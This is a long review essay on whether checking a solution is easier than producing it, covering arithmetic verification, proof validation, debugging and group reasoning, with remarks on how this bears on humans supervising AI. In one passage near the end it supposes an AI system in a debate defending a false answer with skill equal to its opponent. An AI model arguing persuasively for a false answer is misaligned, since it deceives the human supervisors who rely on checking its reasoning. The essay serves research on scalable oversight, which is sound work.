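People take longer over arithmetic with larger numbers, so 8 + 9 is slower than 2 + 3. This offers a way to test the theories, because if checking includes producing, larger numbers should slow both tasks equally. Ashcraft, Fierman and Bartolotta tested this in 1984 with first graders, fifth graders and college students. According to *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification* (Campbell and Tarling, 1996), the effect of larger numbers differed between the tasks only among the first graders. For older children and adults, that supports the first theory,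 that checking includes producing, though not conclusively, because equations with large numbers may also be less familiar and so take longer to recognise. Later experiments gave mixed results.

In a different test in 1990, Zbrodoff and Logan showed people the start of an equation, such as 3 + 4 =, and then, after a delay, the whole equation to judge. If people check by producing the answer, they should work out the 7 during a long delay and then only have to compare it with the answer shown. That comparison should take no longer for 8 + 9 than for 2 + 3. But people still took longer over larger numbers, even when they controlled the delay themselves and could wait until they were ready. Zbrodoff and Logan concluded that people waited for the whole equation and then judged how well it matched their memory.

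Campbell and Tarling reached a similar conclusion from people's mistakes in multiplication. A wrong answer is often the right answer to a problem the person saw a little earlier. For example, someone who has correctly answered 36 to 4 × 9 may later give 36 for a different problem. The researchers alternated between asking people to work out products and asking them to judge whether equations were correct, and counted how often earlier answers carried over in this way.

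When people produced a wrong answer, it matched the answer to an earlier production problem about 90% more often than chance would predict, but it matched the answer in an equation they had earlier judged only about 13% more often than chance. If people judged 4 × 9 = 36 by retrieving the 36, judging the equation should have left nearly as strong a memory trace as producing the answer did. Producing an answer also did not make people more likely to misjudge a later equation. Campbell and Tarling therefore favour a theory in which people judge equations by familiarity.

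Zbrodoff and Logan also cite a patient with brain damage who was less impaired at checking arithmetic than at producing it. They argue that this would be impossible if checking meant producing an answer and then comparing it with the one given. The case is suggestive, but guessing raises scores on true-or-false questions, so the comparison is reliable only if the scores were properly corrected for it.

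People can also check a sum by working it out, as Zbrodoff and Logan point out with the example 9 + 7 = 15. They regard calculation and recognition as alternative strategies, and ask how often people use each. Recognition often seems to be enough for small sums that adults have seen thousands of times. It is less likely to work for a problem that the checker has never seen, because there is no memory for the equation to match.

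### Seeing a proposed answer

People also find it harder to work out an answer independently after seeing a proposed one. In four experiments with 32 people each, Zbrodoff and Logan showed people complete equations such as 3 + 4 = 9 and asked them to ignore the displayed answer and give the correct sum. In the first experiment, people were 56 milliseconds slower on average and made more mistakes when the displayed answer was false than when it was true.

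Half the displayed answers in that experiment were correct, so people had some reason to look at them. In the other three, every displayed answer was false, and the remaining problems had a blank, a letter or a symbol instead. False answers still slowed people down, apparently because people could not help taking in the number on the screen.

The delay is tiny and occurs on sums that people nearly always get right. But it affects checking by solving the problem and comparing answers, a method that is useful mainly because it provides an independent answer. If seeing a false answer slows even the recall of 3 + 4, a worked solution could plausibly have more influence on how someone solves a longer problem. A checker who wants an independent answer would then do better to work it out before reading the solution. The experiments do not test this, since they involve neither long problems nor worked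 solutions.

### Rejecting an answer without working it out

People can also reject some answers by using a rule that every right answer must follow. The sum of two whole numbers is even if both are even or both are odd, and otherwise odd. Someone who knows this can reject 3 + 4 = 8 without knowing what 3 + 4 is. Krueger and Hallford (1984) found that people rejected false sums that broke this rule faster than those that followed it. An answer's size can also show that it is wrong. Ashcraft and Stazyk (1981) found that people rejected answers that were far off, as in 3 + 4 = 20, even faster than they accepted true sums.

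Multiplication has similar shortcuts. A multiple of 5 must end in 0 or 5, so 15 × 4 = 62 has to be wrong. *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?* reports that people rejected false products faster when the products broke this rule or the odd-even rule, and that the rule about 5 helped more. Equations such as 29 × 5 = 142 break both rules, because the product should be odd and end in 5. People rejected these no faster than equations that broke only the rule about 5, which suggests that they used only the more efficient rule.

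Such shortcuts take less competence than producing an answer, and often less time. But they can only prove that an answer is wrong, because a wrong answer may still obey the rule. If wrong answers are equally likely to be odd or even, the odd-even rule catches only half of them. It misses every answer that is off by two, which is why Zbrodoff and Logan made all their false answers wrong by two.

A checker can combine several shortcuts and still not be sure of an answer. The product 83 × 97, for example, must be odd, must end in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, and should be a little over 8,000. These tests rule out 8,052, 8,053 and 9,051, but they allow 8,061 as well as the right answer, 8,051. The checker still has to do the multiplication to accept 8,051 with confidence.

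The same is true of some checks on reasoning. A reader who cannot prove the Seldens' theorem could still show that argument (d) is wrong by changing every 3 to a 4, but an argument that passes this test may still be wrong. These shortcuts can help a less competent checker reject bad work, but accepting good work usually takes more than a shortcut.

### When familiarity misleads

Judging by familiarity can also fail because some false answers are familiar. People are slower to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11, because 12 is the product of 3 and 4. They are also slower to reject a false product from the same times table, such as 4 × 7 = 24, than one from outside it. Campbell and Tarling note that people also make more errors with such answers. The pupils who expected the flawed algebra to earn the best mark may have made a similar mistake about a whole argument, since it had the familiar look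 of a proof.

It can be hard to tell whether people are using a rule or relying on familiarity. Lochy, Seron and colleagues question whether people use the odd-even rule in multiplication, which is that a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. Three-quarters of the products of the digits 2 to 9 are even, so an odd answer may seem wrong simply because odd products are less common. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had 50 people judge products of two even numbers, two odd numbers, and one of each. Anyone using the rule should quickly reject an even answer to 7 × 9. People were slow to reject false even answers, including when both numbers were odd, which is evidence that they were not using the rule.

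This explanation does not apply to Krueger and Hallford's result for addition, because sums of the same digits are odd exactly as often as they are even. People may use the rule for sums and familiarity for products. A checker who applies the rule correctly never rejects a right answer, but one who relies on familiarity can reject a right answer that looks unusual and accept a wrong one that looks ordinary.

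## Whether checking and producing draw on the same abilities

Average success rates do not show whether the people who are good at checking solutions are also good at producing them. If both tasks draw on the same abilities, someone who can't solve a certain kind of problem will probably also be a poor judge of solutions to it. If the abilities differ, it may be possible to find or train good checkers who are weak producers. "Easier" here means possible with less competence, however long it takes.

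Researchers have measured how closely people's scores at checking correlate with their scores at producing. They have also asked whether the same knowledge predicts success at both, looked for people who are good at one and poor at the other, and studied whether practice at one improves the other. Experiments on practice could in principle show the most, because scores on two tasks can correlate when motivation or good teaching improves both, even if the tasks have little else in common.

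Even a high correlation would not mean that the tasks are equally hard. Suppose five students solve 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of a set of problems, and correctly judge 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the solutions. The correlation is perfect, yet every student does 50 percentage points better at checking. Two tasks can also be equally hard on average without any correlation, if different people do well at each.

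### One skill or several

Only two of the Seldens' eight students had proved the theorem themselves, too few to show whether the abilities to prove and to check are related. Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, used results from 153 undergraduate mathematics students to examine whether constructing, validating and comprehending proofs are one skill or several. Comprehending means reading a proof that one knows to be correct in order to understand it.

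They compared structural equation models, which treat a skill as something that can't be observed directly but affects a student's results on several tasks. If a single skill underlies both validation and construction, a student's result on one validation task should predict their results on construction tasks about as well as on other validation tasks, after adjusting for differences in task quality. If validation is a separate skill, results on validation tasks should correlate more strongly with each other than with results on construction tasks.

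Raw correlations between checking and producing scores are not enough to tell whether the two draw on the same abilities, because short tests contain a lot of random error. The correlation between two tests is roughly the correlation between the skills they measure multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities (1 for a test with no random error). Two tests of the same skill, each with a reliability of 0.7, would therefore correlate at only about 0.7.

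Neuhaus-Eckhardt and colleagues compared five models of how construction, comprehension and validation are related, ranging from a single overall skill to three separate ones. The best-fitting model had two skills, one for construction and one for comprehension and validation combined. The two skills were highly related, but the researchers concluded that they are separate.

This is good evidence that checking a proof and writing one are not simply the same skill. But students who were weak at one were mostly weak at the other, so it gives little reason to expect many good checkers among people who write proofs badly. The proportion depends on how strongly the two skills correlate. For example, if both skills follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, about 20% of people who are below average at producing are above average at checking. At a correlation of 0.9, about 14% are.

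The grouping of validation with comprehension is more surprising, because two members of the team had argued in 2016 that validation is closer to construction than other kinds of proof reading are, since people check their own steps as they write. The new result makes sense if people check a proof mainly by understanding it, and it fits the eye-tracking experiment in which readers behaved almost identically whether they were validating a proof or trying to comprehend it. It could also reflect the form of the tasks, since comprehension and validation both start from a finished text and construction does not. The distinction would still matter for supervising AI, because the supervisor also starts from a finished text.

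All 153 students were studying mathematics, so the correlation among them cannot show how well someone with no mathematical training would check a proof.

### The knowledge behind both skills

Checking might require a smaller set of abilities than producing, even if the two skills go together. Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016), in *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics*, expected this because a producer has to generate an argument of several steps and a checker does not. They gave 66 students who had finished their first semester of university mathematics tests of six resources:

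- conceptual knowledge, meaning what mathematical ideas mean and how they are connected
- procedural knowledge, such as how to carry out a calculation
- strategic knowledge, meaning which methods suit which problems
- logical inference
- general problem-solving
- metacognitive awareness, or keeping track of one's own thinking.

Each student then judged four purported proofs of one statement about whole numbers. Only one was sound.

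| Argument | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Sound proof | 81.8% |
| Generalises from examples | 86.4% |
| Contains a step that does not follow | 45.5% |
| Has the wrong overall structure | 22.7% |

The students judged the arguments correctly 59% of the time. Sommerhoff and colleagues note that this is better than chance, but a student who rejected every argument would have scored 75%. The students rejected the argument with the wrong structure only slightly more often than the sound proof (22.7% against 18.2%). Some also accepted flawed arguments after pointing out the flaw, so a wrong verdict did not always mean they had missed it.

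Only conceptual knowledge and metacognitive awareness significantly predicted good verdicts; problem-solving, procedural knowledge and strategic knowledge did not. Conceptual knowledge helped most with the structural flaw. Sommerhoff and colleagues suggest that validating proofs depends on fewer abilities than constructing them and might therefore be a better way to start learning about proof.

One of the flawed arguments shows how checking a proof and producing one could draw on different abilities. The argument is that a³ + 3a² + 2a is always a multiple of 3 because the coefficients 1, 3 and 2 add up to 6. The conclusion is true, but the rule behind it is false. The coefficients of a³ + 2a² add up to 3, but when a = 2 the expression equals 16, which is not a multiple of 3. A correct proof needs another idea, such as rewriting the original expression as a(a + 1)(a + 2), the product of three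 consecutive numbers, one of which must be a multiple of 3. A student could find the counterexample without thinking of the factorisation.

The statistical evidence for the suggestion is weaker. A study of 66 people would miss a true simple correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, so problem-solving may have helped a little. The students also wrote no proofs for the study, so the comparison with construction relied on earlier research. *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills* (Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer, 2021) reviews two studies of school geometry in which problem-solving did contribute to writing proofs. In one of these studies, problem-solving and basic knowledge together accounted for 41.6% of the variation in proof writing.

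Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer (2025), in *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills*, measured the same six resources and both proof skills in 64 first-year students. Mathematical resources, particularly conceptual knowledge, were crucial for both constructing and validating proofs. Strategic knowledge mattered more than earlier research had suggested. General resources, such as problem-solving, had no significant effect after accounting for mathematical resources. These results remove much of the contrast proposed in the 2016 study. However, the two samples are similar enough that they may include some of the same students, so the later study may not be an independent test.

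Two tasks can rely on the same knowledge and still differ in difficulty. Vocabulary, for example, helps people both read and write a foreign language, but most learners can read texts they could not have written. Still, conceptual knowledge is what novices most obviously lack, so these results make it unlikely that novices could check proofs well just by reading carefully.

### Finding an error and correcting it

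Asking people to find and correct errors combines checking and producing. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three flawed solutions to 16 pupils at a selective school in Shanghai. Eight were very strong at mathematics, including six who had won prizes in a national competition, and eight were average for the school.

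The strong pupils found all three errors and wrote correct solutions to the two problems that had a solution. On those two problems, the average pupils found the error in 10 of 16 attempts but wrote a correct solution in only 5.

One of these problems asks for the smallest value of 1/x + 2/y when x and y are positive and add up to 1. The flawed solution combines two inequalities to get 4√2, or about 5.66. But the first is an equality only when x = y and the second only when y = 2x, so the expression never reaches that value. A pupil who notices this knows the solution is wrong but still does not have the answer. One way to find it is to multiply the expression by x + y, which equals 1. This gives 3 + y/x + 2x/y, whose smallest value is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

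The average pupils did worst on a trick argument that "proves" 5 > 16. It starts from the true statement log(1/4) > log(1/5), multiplies the left side by 2 and the right side by 1, and concludes that log(1/16) > log(1/5), so 1/16 > 1/5 and 5 > 16. The multiplication step is wrong because both logarithms are negative, so doubling the left side makes it smaller. Everyone could check the answer, since it takes no skill to see that 5 > 16 is false, but only two of the eight average pupils could check the reasoning and say which step was wrong.

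Stronger pupils in the study did better at everything, which supports a link between checking and producing. Average pupils found more errors than they could correct, so the study also supports a gap in difficulty. It probably exaggerates the link, because it compared prizewinners with average pupils and left out everyone in between. All three solutions contained errors, so the study could not measure how often pupils would reject correct ones.

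### Good programmers who debug badly

Programmers do something similar when they debug, or find and fix errors in a program. In *Debugging*, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008) interviewed 21 students at seven colleges and universities and gave each of them one program to write and another to debug. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers, but some of the good programmers debugged badly. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2005) examined records of 193 students' work in an introductory Java course and also found that many students who understood programming well were poor at debugging, according to a summary in Gale and Sentance's *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025).

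Many good programmers debug badly, but few good debuggers program badly. This suggests that debugging requires programming ability and something more, such as knowing the common types of bug or searching methodically. If checking took only part of a producer's competence, the pattern should be reversed.

However, the pattern could come from where researchers draw the line between good and bad. Suppose 100 students rank in the same order in programming and debugging, and researchers call the top 60 good programmers and the top 30 good debuggers. Every good debugger is then a good programmer, but only half the good programmers are good debuggers, even though a single ability explains all the results. To show that the two skills draw on different abilities, researchers would need students whose rankings in them clearly differ.

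Ahmadzadeh and colleagues offer some evidence that checking and producing draw on different abilities. According to *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly, 2023), the good programmers who debugged badly did not understand the program's structure. They blamed this on someone else having written it. A person checking someone else's program has to work out from the text what each part is for, which the writer already knows.

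Debugging also differs from checking, which makes these results hard to apply. Programmers normally start debugging after seeing a program fail, so they already know it has a flaw and often have an input that triggers the failure. A checker has to decide whether there is a flaw at all. Debugging is easier than checking in this respect, but it also includes repair, which is a kind of producing.

The students Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those they found, so nearly all their failures came from not finding the bug. Less experienced programmers may find repair harder. Gale and Sentance recorded 73 English pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14, correcting short Python programs. Most could partly locate the errors but often struggled to fix them, and sometimes added new ones. The exercises stated how many errors each program contained, another form of help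 that checkers don't usually have.

### Reading code and writing it

Other researchers have compared writing code with two ways of reading it, tracing and explaining. Tracing means working through a program line by line to find out what it does with a particular input. Explaining means describing in plain English what the whole program does, for example "it finds the largest number in a list".

Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exam answers of students who had taken one semester of programming. Marks for tracing and explaining code both correlated with marks for writing it. Together, marks for explaining code and tracing loops accounted for 46% of the variation in writing marks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009), in *Further evidence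 of a relationship between explaining, tracing and writing skills*, used a different statistical method and again found significant relationships between these skills.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, credit Lopez and colleagues with the first evidence for a hierarchy of these skills, in which students learn to read code before they can write it. If that is right, students should go through a stage when they can follow programs they could not have written. But correlations from a single exam cannot show which skill comes first, because students who practise more or find programming easier would tend to get higher marks in everything.

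Following a program is also only part of checking it. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 stored as the largest, then goes through the list and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. Someone who traces it with 3, 7 and 5 will correctly get 7, but with −3 and −7 the program gives 0 instead of −3. A reader could trace the program perfectly and explain its purpose correctly without thinking to try a list of only negative numbers. Scores for tracing and explaining may therefore overstate how well students would check programs.

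### Judging other people's answers

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that in many fields the skills needed to do something well are the same ones needed to recognise whether anyone has done it well. They tested students at Cornell University on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

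Most of the statistical criticism concerns this gap. Suppose that all students guess that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by more than 20. The weakest students will look much worse at judging themselves, even though no student's guess contains any information about their ability. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that a general tendency to rate oneself above average, together with random error in the tests, could produce the original pattern. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) used methods that avoid this problem to compare 929 people's estimates of their intelligence with their test scores, and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately.

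Another part of the 1999 paper is closer to checking and less open to this criticism. Kruger and Dunning invited students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters on the grammar test to grade five other students' answers. The top quarter's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. The students were judging other people's work, so overconfidence about their own results cannot explain the difference.

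But someone grading a grammar test has no reasoning to follow. The grader mostly has to work out the right answer and compare it with the one on the page, so it is unsurprising that people who knew less grammar graded worse. The experiment supports the claim that checking draws on the ability to produce answers when the checker sees only the answers. It is weaker evidence about solutions with explained steps, because the checker could learn from the explanations.

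### Whether practice at one improves the other

If checking and producing share an ability, practice at one should improve the other. *Current Status and Perspectives of Debugging in the K12 Classroom* (Michaeli and Romeike, 2019), a review of debugging research, describes an experiment in which Allwood and Björhag gave some undergraduates written hints about debugging. These students made about as many bugs as a comparison group but removed significantly more of them. In another study from the review, Chmiel and Loui offered voluntary debugging exercises over a semester. Students who did them debugged their programs faster, but their exam results were only slightly better.

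Both results suggest that people can get better at finding errors without getting much better at avoiding them. That would be encouraging for training checkers, although hints are not the same as lasting training. The volunteers may have been more motivated than other students. This would make the small difference in exam results more striking, but it would also make it less clear how much the exercises themselves sped up debugging.

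Regular exercises in checking proofs can help students improve their own proofs, according to a study by Powers and colleagues (2010) cited in Gamage's *Scaffold-Write-Debug* (2026). Gamage used similar exercises in a real analysis course with 25 students, who completed partly written proofs, wrote related ones themselves and then corrected flawed ones.

One of the flawed proofs is of the claim that x² approaches 4 as x approaches 2. For any allowed error ε, a proof has to give a distance δ such that x² is within ε of 4 whenever x is within δ of 2. The flawed proof uses δ = ε/|x + 2|, which depends on x, although the same δ has to work for every x in the range. A student who learns to notice this mistake in someone else's proof could plausibly avoid it in the next one they write. Several students reported that the exercises had made them more critical of their own arguments. There was no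 comparison group, and Gamage acknowledges that the rest of the teaching also contributed to the students' progress.

The best-controlled experiment used a task that falls between reading a proof and writing one. In *Efficiency of Learning from Proof Blocks Versus Writing Proofs* (2022), Poulsen, Gertner and colleagues randomly assigned 332 students to different ways of practising proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first number and that, if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. One group wrote five proofs from scratch, another put the scrambled lines of the same proofs in order, and a third did some of each.

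A week later, all the students wrote proofs. The average score rose from 16.7% to 51.6% among those who had only rearranged lines, and from 16.9% to 50.3% among those who had practised writing proofs. Rearranging had taken 11 minutes on average and writing had taken 43. To order the lines, students have to judge which step can follow which, as a checker does, but they do not have to invent any steps. Practice without inventing steps may therefore improve proof writing as much as practice in writing whole proofs. But all the students had also read the same lecture notes, and no group read the notes without practising, so the notes alone could have produced the improvement, as Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge.

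A 2021 experiment by Sommerhoff and colleagues gives weaker support for transfer from checking proofs to writing them. The researchers taught mathematics students several of the resources behind proof skills as the students practiced writing proofs. One resource was knowledge of what makes a proof acceptable, such as the rule against assuming the conclusion. The researchers tested this knowledge by asking students to judge purported proofs. The training clearly improved the resources overall, but its short-term effects on students' proof skills were mixed. Students with weaker previous results seemed to benefit most. The training was fairly short, and students may need more practice before they can use such knowledge in their own proofs.

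## Whether people recognise a right answer they could not find

People who are weak at producing solutions tend to be weak at checking them too, but they may still recognise some solutions they could not find. The best evidence comes from short puzzles that most people get wrong despite having all the knowledge they need. Many of these people accept the right answer once someone explains it. Checking counts as "easier" here if someone who failed to produce the solution can still check it.

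### A puzzle with a two-line solution

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) used this puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. She is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Does it follow that someone married is looking at someone unmarried? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined", because they aren't told whether Linda is married. The right answer is "yes" whether or not she is. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

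The researchers gave the puzzle to 215 people online. Only 19 chose "yes" and explained it correctly, while 166 gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. Each of those 166 then read a short argument for the right answer, based on one that another participant had written. Of these, 65 (39%) were persuaded, and nearly all of them could then explain the answer themselves. The 19 who were right read an argument for the wrong answer, and none changed their minds. In two follow-up experiments, arguments for the right answer persuaded 42% and 49% of the people who had been wrong. People who were very confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds.

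These rates are far higher than the 9% who solved the puzzle unaided. Many people could therefore check a solution they had failed to produce. But more than half of those who had answered wrongly still rejected a correct two-line proof.

People accepted the right answer much less often when they only saw it than when they also read an argument for it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, told some people who had got a puzzle wrong that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes". None of them changed their answer. When the experimenters said that "yes" was correct, 39% accepted it, but only about a third of those could give a complete argument for it. When the experimenters also supplied an argument, 78% accepted the answer.

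Incomplete arguments persuaded 22% of the people who had been wrong, compared with 50% for complete ones. In one incomplete argument, the participant had written only that the statement would be true whatever Linda's marital status. Of the 26 people who accepted an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one, so they had evidently worked out the missing step. These results fit Selden and Selden's view that a checker has to supply whatever the author leaves out, and they suggest that many people who can follow a full explanation can't fill even a small gap.

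### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The argumentative theory, which the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber published in 2011, offers a general explanation for why people might judge reasons better than they produce them. It holds that reasoning works best when people are trying to convince each other. As Trouche, Johansson and colleagues explain in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), a speaker can sensibly start with a weak argument, because it takes little effort and the listener's objections will show what needs improving. The listener has more to lose, because accepting a weak argument could mean accepting something false. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber call the production of reasons "biased and lazy" and the evaluation of other people's reasons "much more objective and demanding".

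On this theory, people judge other people's arguments better than their own largely because they try harder, so it gives no reason to expect them to judge arguments beyond their knowledge well. The extra effort also depends on their disagreeing with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, in which people who agreed with an argument's conclusion were more likely to call the argument valid and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. A supervisor who already expects an AI system's answer to be right may therefore check its reasoning lazily.

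### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Comparing how critically people treat their own arguments and other people's is hard because the arguments differ in quality. Trouche and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They asked 237 US participants to answer five short logic problems and explain each answer. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds.

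For one problem, the researchers switched the labels. Participants who had given an invalid answer saw the valid one presented as their own, and saw their real answer and argument presented as someone else's. Those who had given the valid answer saw a common invalid one presented as theirs. Just over half the participants later said they had noticed a switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. They then ran a second experiment with 174 new participants, of whom 46% said they had noticed. The others often rejected their own arguments:

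| Experiment | People who did not notice | Rejected their own argument | Rejected it when invalid | Rejected it when valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 56% | 66% | 41% |
| Second | 86 | 58% | 69% | 43% |

People rejected more than half of the arguments they had given a few minutes earlier, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. The share of people with a valid answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

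The second experiment also tested whether people improve just by seeing a problem again. Participants gave a quick answer, then returned to the problem to write an argument for their answer, which they could change. Those who later missed the switch abandoned valid answers about as often as invalid ones (24% and 20%), so thinking about the problem again while defending their own answer did not help them.

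The experiments are good evidence that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, but the participants were not very accurate. They rejected invalid arguments only about 25 percentage points more often than valid ones, where perfect judgment would give a gap of 100. They also accepted about a third of their own invalid arguments a second time, even with the valid answer on the screen. Some who rejected an invalid argument may have preferred the other answer without finding a flaw in the argument. Participants who noticed the switch were more likely to have been right in the first place, so excluding them left out many of the more competent people.

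### One correct member against the rest

Someone who knows the right answer can reply to objections in a discussion, which isn't possible in a printed argument. Psychologists say that "truth wins" when one member having the right answer is enough for the group to adopt it. To test this, Trouche and colleagues (2014) asked 98 students at a Swiss university to solve the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% were right after the discussion.

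All 11 groups with at least one member who had been right alone ended with the right answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident person had been wrong, so the members who were right did not win just by being more confident.

The students then tried two new puzzles alone. The correct answer to one was "cannot be determined", so students could not solve both by always answering "yes". Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both, so most had understood the argument well enough to use it again. Some of the others may have gone along with their group without understanding, or understood the argument but failed to apply it to a new case.

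The researchers left out one group that had rejected the right answer even though one member had found it. The group argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers or people in civil unions. The researchers considered this a defensible reason. The group was questioning the assumption behind the whole two-line proof, that Linda must be one or the other.

Right answers can also spread through larger groups. Claidière and colleagues gave the Linda puzzle and another short puzzle to 226 students in Lyon, in 12 groups of about 19. In half the groups, students could talk to their neighbours. The right answer spread quickly in these groups, even where only two of 14 students or three of 24 had it at the start. In the other groups, students could only show each other their answers, and they improved no faster than they had alone. In one of the groups that could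 talk, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and everyone was still wrong at the end.

### When a right answer is demonstrable

Truth does not win on every problem. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) proposed four conditions for a group to be able to recognise a right answer:

- The members agree on a system for settling the question, such as algebra.
- They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
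- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution if someone proposes it.
- A member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

The third condition matters most for supervising AI. In a passage that Trouche and colleagues quote, Laughlin and Ellis write that these members need "sufficient knowledge of the system to recognize and accept a correct solution". Everyone who tries the puzzle about Linda meets this condition, because they know what being married means and can consider two cases. Those who fail don't think of considering both. The puzzle experiments therefore show that people can check a solution when they lack only the idea, but don't show that they can do so without the necessary knowledge.

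Discussion can do harm when no one in the group understands the concepts a problem depends on. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, children did worse after discussing a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. All points on a turning wheel have the same angular speed, because they complete a turn in the same time, but points near the rim travel faster. Trouche and colleagues reply that the children presumably did not know these concepts, and that the arguments for the wrong answer may have been quite sensible given what they did know. This is a reasonable defence of people's ability to judge arguments, but it limits that ability to problems whose concepts they already understand. An untrained person judging specialist work is in much the same position as the children.

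Even people who know all the concepts may not recognise the right answer if a wrong one is appealing. Trouche and colleagues also gave three arithmetic puzzles to 151 French ten-year-olds. In one, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector has paid €140 and received €160, so the profit is €20. The usual wrong answer is €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for looks like a loss that cancels the first gain.

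Groups with at least one correct member settled on the right answer in only eight of 13 cases on this puzzle, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two. The most confident children often convinced their group even when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that children who had the right answer could not explain what was wrong with the other one. Persuading people in such cases may require showing where the wrong argument fails as well as giving the right one.

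### Harder problems

On some problems, a group member with the right answer needs the support of another correct member to persuade the group. Psychologists call this pattern "truth-supported wins". *Group Problem Solving*, a set of course notes from the University of Oregon, lists it alongside "truth wins" among the informal rules groups use to reach decisions.

A group can be much less likely to succeed if a member with the right answer needs support from another who also found it. Suppose a group has four members, and each has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone, independently of the others. At least one member will be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but at least two will be right only 35% of the time.

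*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately at working out a rule from examples. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, as one would expect if a correct member needs a supporter to persuade the group. But they did as well as the best individual at rejecting rules that did not fit the evidence.

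This difference makes sense because one counterexample refutes a rule, whereas several rules may fit the same examples. The sequence 2, 4, 8 rules out "every number is odd", but it fits both "each number is double the one before" and "the numbers are even and increasing". A group member who has thought of the correct rule may therefore be unable to prove it to the others.

In older research, too, groups sometimes failed to choose the right answer even when most members knew it. According to *Group deliberation*, a set of teaching notes, Thorndike found in 1938 that such groups chose it 79% of the time.

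Confidence can also persuade people by itself. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Zarnoth and Sniezek asked pairs to solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers had directly observed groups at work, so it was unclear how often correct members demonstrated their solutions.

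### From puzzles to long technical solutions

The puzzles are much easier to check than most technical work. The solution to the Linda puzzle needs a single idea in everyday language, and a reader can keep the whole argument in mind. A long proof or program may depend on many ideas, some involving concepts the reader has never met, and each additional idea makes a misunderstanding more likely.

A more serious limitation is that accepting a sound argument does not show that someone would reject an unsound one. In the experiments with a single printed argument, people who had the wrong answer read a sound argument, and people who had the right answer read an unsound one. The second group could reject the unsound argument without finding its flaw, because they already knew the answer. So the experiments did not test how often people who can't solve a problem accept a convincing argument for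 a wrong answer.

Trouche and colleagues came closer in a control experiment that changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. If Linda is married, Paul is looking at a married person, and if she is not, no married person is looking at another. The correct answer is therefore "cannot be determined", and the argument for "yes" from the original puzzle no longer works. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind after reading that argument.

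This is good evidence that the wording alone did not persuade people in the original experiment. But all 26 had started with the right answer, which was also the intuitive one. The argument was an ordinary participant's explanation of a different question, and nobody had written it to deceive them.

A better test would give people who can't solve a problem either a sound argument or a polished unsound one, and compare how often they accept each. The adults in Sun and colleagues' study judged both sound and flawed solutions, but most could probably have solved the problems themselves. The discussion groups did not provide this test either, because the members who were wrong were ordinary students who believed what they were saying. In a debate between AI systems, by contrast, the one defending a false answer may be as skilled as its opponent.

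## Whether the comparison holds for solutions written by AI

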